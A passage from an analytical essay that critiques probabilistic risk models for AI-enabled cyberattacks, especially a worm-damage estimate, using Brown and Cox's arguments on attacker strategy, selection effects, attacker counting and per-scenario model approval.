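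This is a problem for a government that publishes its list of vulnerable targets, but much less of a problem when modelling worms, since a hacker has little use for a published estimate of TA2's willingness.

#### What the attacker finds out first

In another of Brown and Cox's cases, an attack on city A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on city B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths either to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in both. B is the better target for the attacker, so a simple analysis recommends protecting only B.

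But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker would then attack A, which has no protection. On average, protecting B alone would then save 540,000 lives, while protecting both cities would save 576,000.

Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't account for knowledge that only the attackers have, but they accept that analysts can model what attackers might learn. A defender who expected the attacker to investigate B could set the chances of attack at 60% for B and 40% for A, and an ordinary expected-value calculation would then favour protecting both cities. The case is therefore an argument against relying only on the defender's own information, not against using probabilities.

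#### What past attacks can hide

The next table shows the numbers of successful attacks in a case where Brown and Cox divide attackers into an elite group and an ordinary one.

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Within each group of attackers, B succeeds about twice as often as A. The first row shows A succeeding four times as often as B only because elite attackers usually choose A. A defender who saw only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If this pushed attackers from A to B, more of their attacks would succeed.

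The history of worms may mislead in a similar way, because states have mostly used their best exploits for spying. The small number of destructive worms partly reflects this preference among skilled attackers, so it is weak evidence of what they would do if exploits became plentiful or spying became harder.

Patience can distort the record too. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success in five months out of six and an 80% chance in the other. Attackers who never wait succeed 30% of the time on average. An attacker who waits for a good month succeeds 80% of the time, after about six months. A success rate taken from hasty attackers would be far too low for a patient one. Brown and Cox argue that a formula that leaves out the attacker's decision rule can't distinguish between the two.

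#### Invented cases and real forecasts

Ezell also complained that such toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is logically correct, but it doesn't show how often the formula fails or by how much. In the case of the two cities, better advice saves only about 7% more lives.

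Brown and Cox have a stronger objection to the evidence for expert forecasts. Ezell had cited a US military system for forecasting international crises, which had a target of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation which found that naive models came close to that target by relying largely on the recent past. A model that only predicts that the recent past will continue misses every new conflict. The same method would seem accurate for worms. Someone who predicted each year that it would be like the previous one would have been right in 15 of the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, but would have missed WannaCry and NotPetya.

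In its 2010 review, the National Research Council took a position between the two sides. It advised the Department of Homeland Security to keep treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which doesn't require multiplying them, and to recognise how complicated each term is for terrorism. The Council also said that quantitative models aren't always the best approach and, citing Cox's article, warned that the pitfalls of risk analysis tools can sometimes invalidate the results.

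#### Modelling the attacker's decision

Cox and others proposed replacing the formula with two-level models. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* explains that the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. Adversarial risk analysis extends this to a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants or believes. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims and beliefs, works out the attacker's best choice for each combination, and adds up how often each attack is the best choice.

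For example, suppose a gang can either make $3 million from ordinary ransomware or release a worm instead. The analyst thinks the worm would bring in between nothing and $4 million, with every amount equally likely. The gang knows the true figure and takes whichever option pays more.

| Change | Chance that the gang chooses the worm |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| New measures cut what a worm would earn by 20% | 6% |
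| New measures cut what ransomware earns to $2 million | 50% |

Neither measure would change the estimated chance of a worm if willingness were fixed. But when the gang can choose how to attack, slightly reducing what worms earn prevents most of the attacks, while successful action against ransomware doubles the risk of a worm. The figures are invented, but they show why an analyst comparing defences needs to know what else the attacker could do.

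But these models need even more information about attackers' motives, on which the survey respondents already disagreed most. They are also less useful for vandals, whose rewards are hard to measure. Among a million hobbyists, individual choices largely average out, so a fixed probability may be a reasonable approximation. A single change of plan could matter much more among a few hundred gangs and terrorist groups, or among five states.

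### One attack and one scenario

Counting only the first attack in a year understates the expected loss only slightly when attacks are rare. If attacks arrive independently, a 4.2% chance of at least one means an average of 0.043 attacks a year, and a 20.5% chance means 0.23. Counting every attack would raise the expected loss by about 2% in the first case and 12% in the second.

The rule matters much more when there are many capable attackers. If 100 willing hackers each had a 2% chance of being capable, there would be two attacks a year on average, and the rule would leave out more than half of them. With 1,000 willing hackers, there would be 20 attacks a year on average, and the rule would leave out 95% of them.

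But 20 worms would cost less than 20 times as much as one. Several might exploit the same flaw, and the first of those would prompt people to install the fix. A worm also can't destroy files that an earlier one has already destroyed. The total would probably be between one and 20 times the cost of a single worm, and the worm model gives the bottom of that range.

Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that cause more than $1 billion of damage, so their model omits smaller attacks. If AI led to 3,000 extra ransomware attacks a year that cost $1 million each, the model would show no change, even though the added loss of $3 billion is within the range they estimate for worms.

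Some harms outside the model are hard to express in dollars. China's 2015 hack of the US Office of Personnel Management, for example, exposed security clearance data on millions of Americans. Similarly, the National Research Council noticed that assessments counting only deaths and financial losses tended to rank terrorism well below natural hazards and accidents, because the figures left out the fear terrorism causes.

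Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because of the suspected bottleneck, which is a good reason to study them first. But an AI model that became somewhat better at phishing, reconnaissance and moving through networks could add a lot of risk from other kinds of attack while barely changing the worm estimate.

A company that checks one scenario at a time could therefore approve a model that is too dangerous overall. Suppose a model adds $2 billion a year of expected damage in each of ten scenarios, and the company accepts anything below $5 billion per scenario. The model passes every check but adds $20 billion a year in total.

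Adding up separate scenarios can also exaggerate the risk. The same gang might appear in three models, each of which assumes that it works full time on one kind of attack. If each kind would cause $2 billion of damage a year, the three models add up to $6 billion, although the gang has time to cause only $2 billion. To get the total right, an analyst has to consider how attackers choose to divide their time.

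### Which faults matter most?

The next table applies several of these corrections to the same case. AI raises TA2's exploit capability to 25%, and a worm causes $10 billion in damage. The other inputs stay at the paper's baseline except where the table shows a different value. In the last four rows, both of TA2's skills vary from hacker to hacker.

| Change to the calculation | Added loss per year |
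|---|---|
| None | $160 million |
| A TA2 worm costs $1 billion | $16 million |
| Every attack counts, not only the first | $170 million |
| The strongest states also become twice as willing | $440 million |
| 1.9 willing TA2 hackers | $360 million |
| 10 willing TA2 hackers | $1.7 billion |
| 100 willing TA2 hackers | $8.2 billion |
| 100 willing TA2 hackers, and every attack counts | $20 billion |

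The way the worm estimate counts attackers is potentially its most serious fault. With 100 willing hackers, correcting it multiplies the added loss by about 50, to $8.2 billion. If the uncertainty about the remaining steps is common to all the hackers, the added loss falls to about $690 million, still more than four times the original figure.

The damage figure comes next, since assuming that TA2's worms do less damage could cut the estimate by a factor of ten. A change in states' willingness could nearly triple the estimate. The first-attack rule causes little error by itself, but becomes important if there are many capable attackers.

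Attackers' strategic choices hardly affect this estimate. With the paper's inputs, criminal and terrorist groups (TA3) cause so little of the baseline risk that doubling their willingness adds only about $8 million a year. Strategic choices matter more when choosing defences, because a defence that looks good when probabilities are fixed may push attackers towards worse attacks.

The narrow scope is probably a larger problem than any of these for estimating the total harm from AI-assisted hacking. Even a modest rise in ordinary cybercrime could do more damage than the added worms, and no correction to the worm formula would show it.

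The counting fault is easier to reduce. A future survey could ask how many members of each class would release a worm if they could, instead of whether at least one would. It could then ask whether a capability estimate of 25% means that a quarter of them would succeed or that there is a 25% chance that all of them would.
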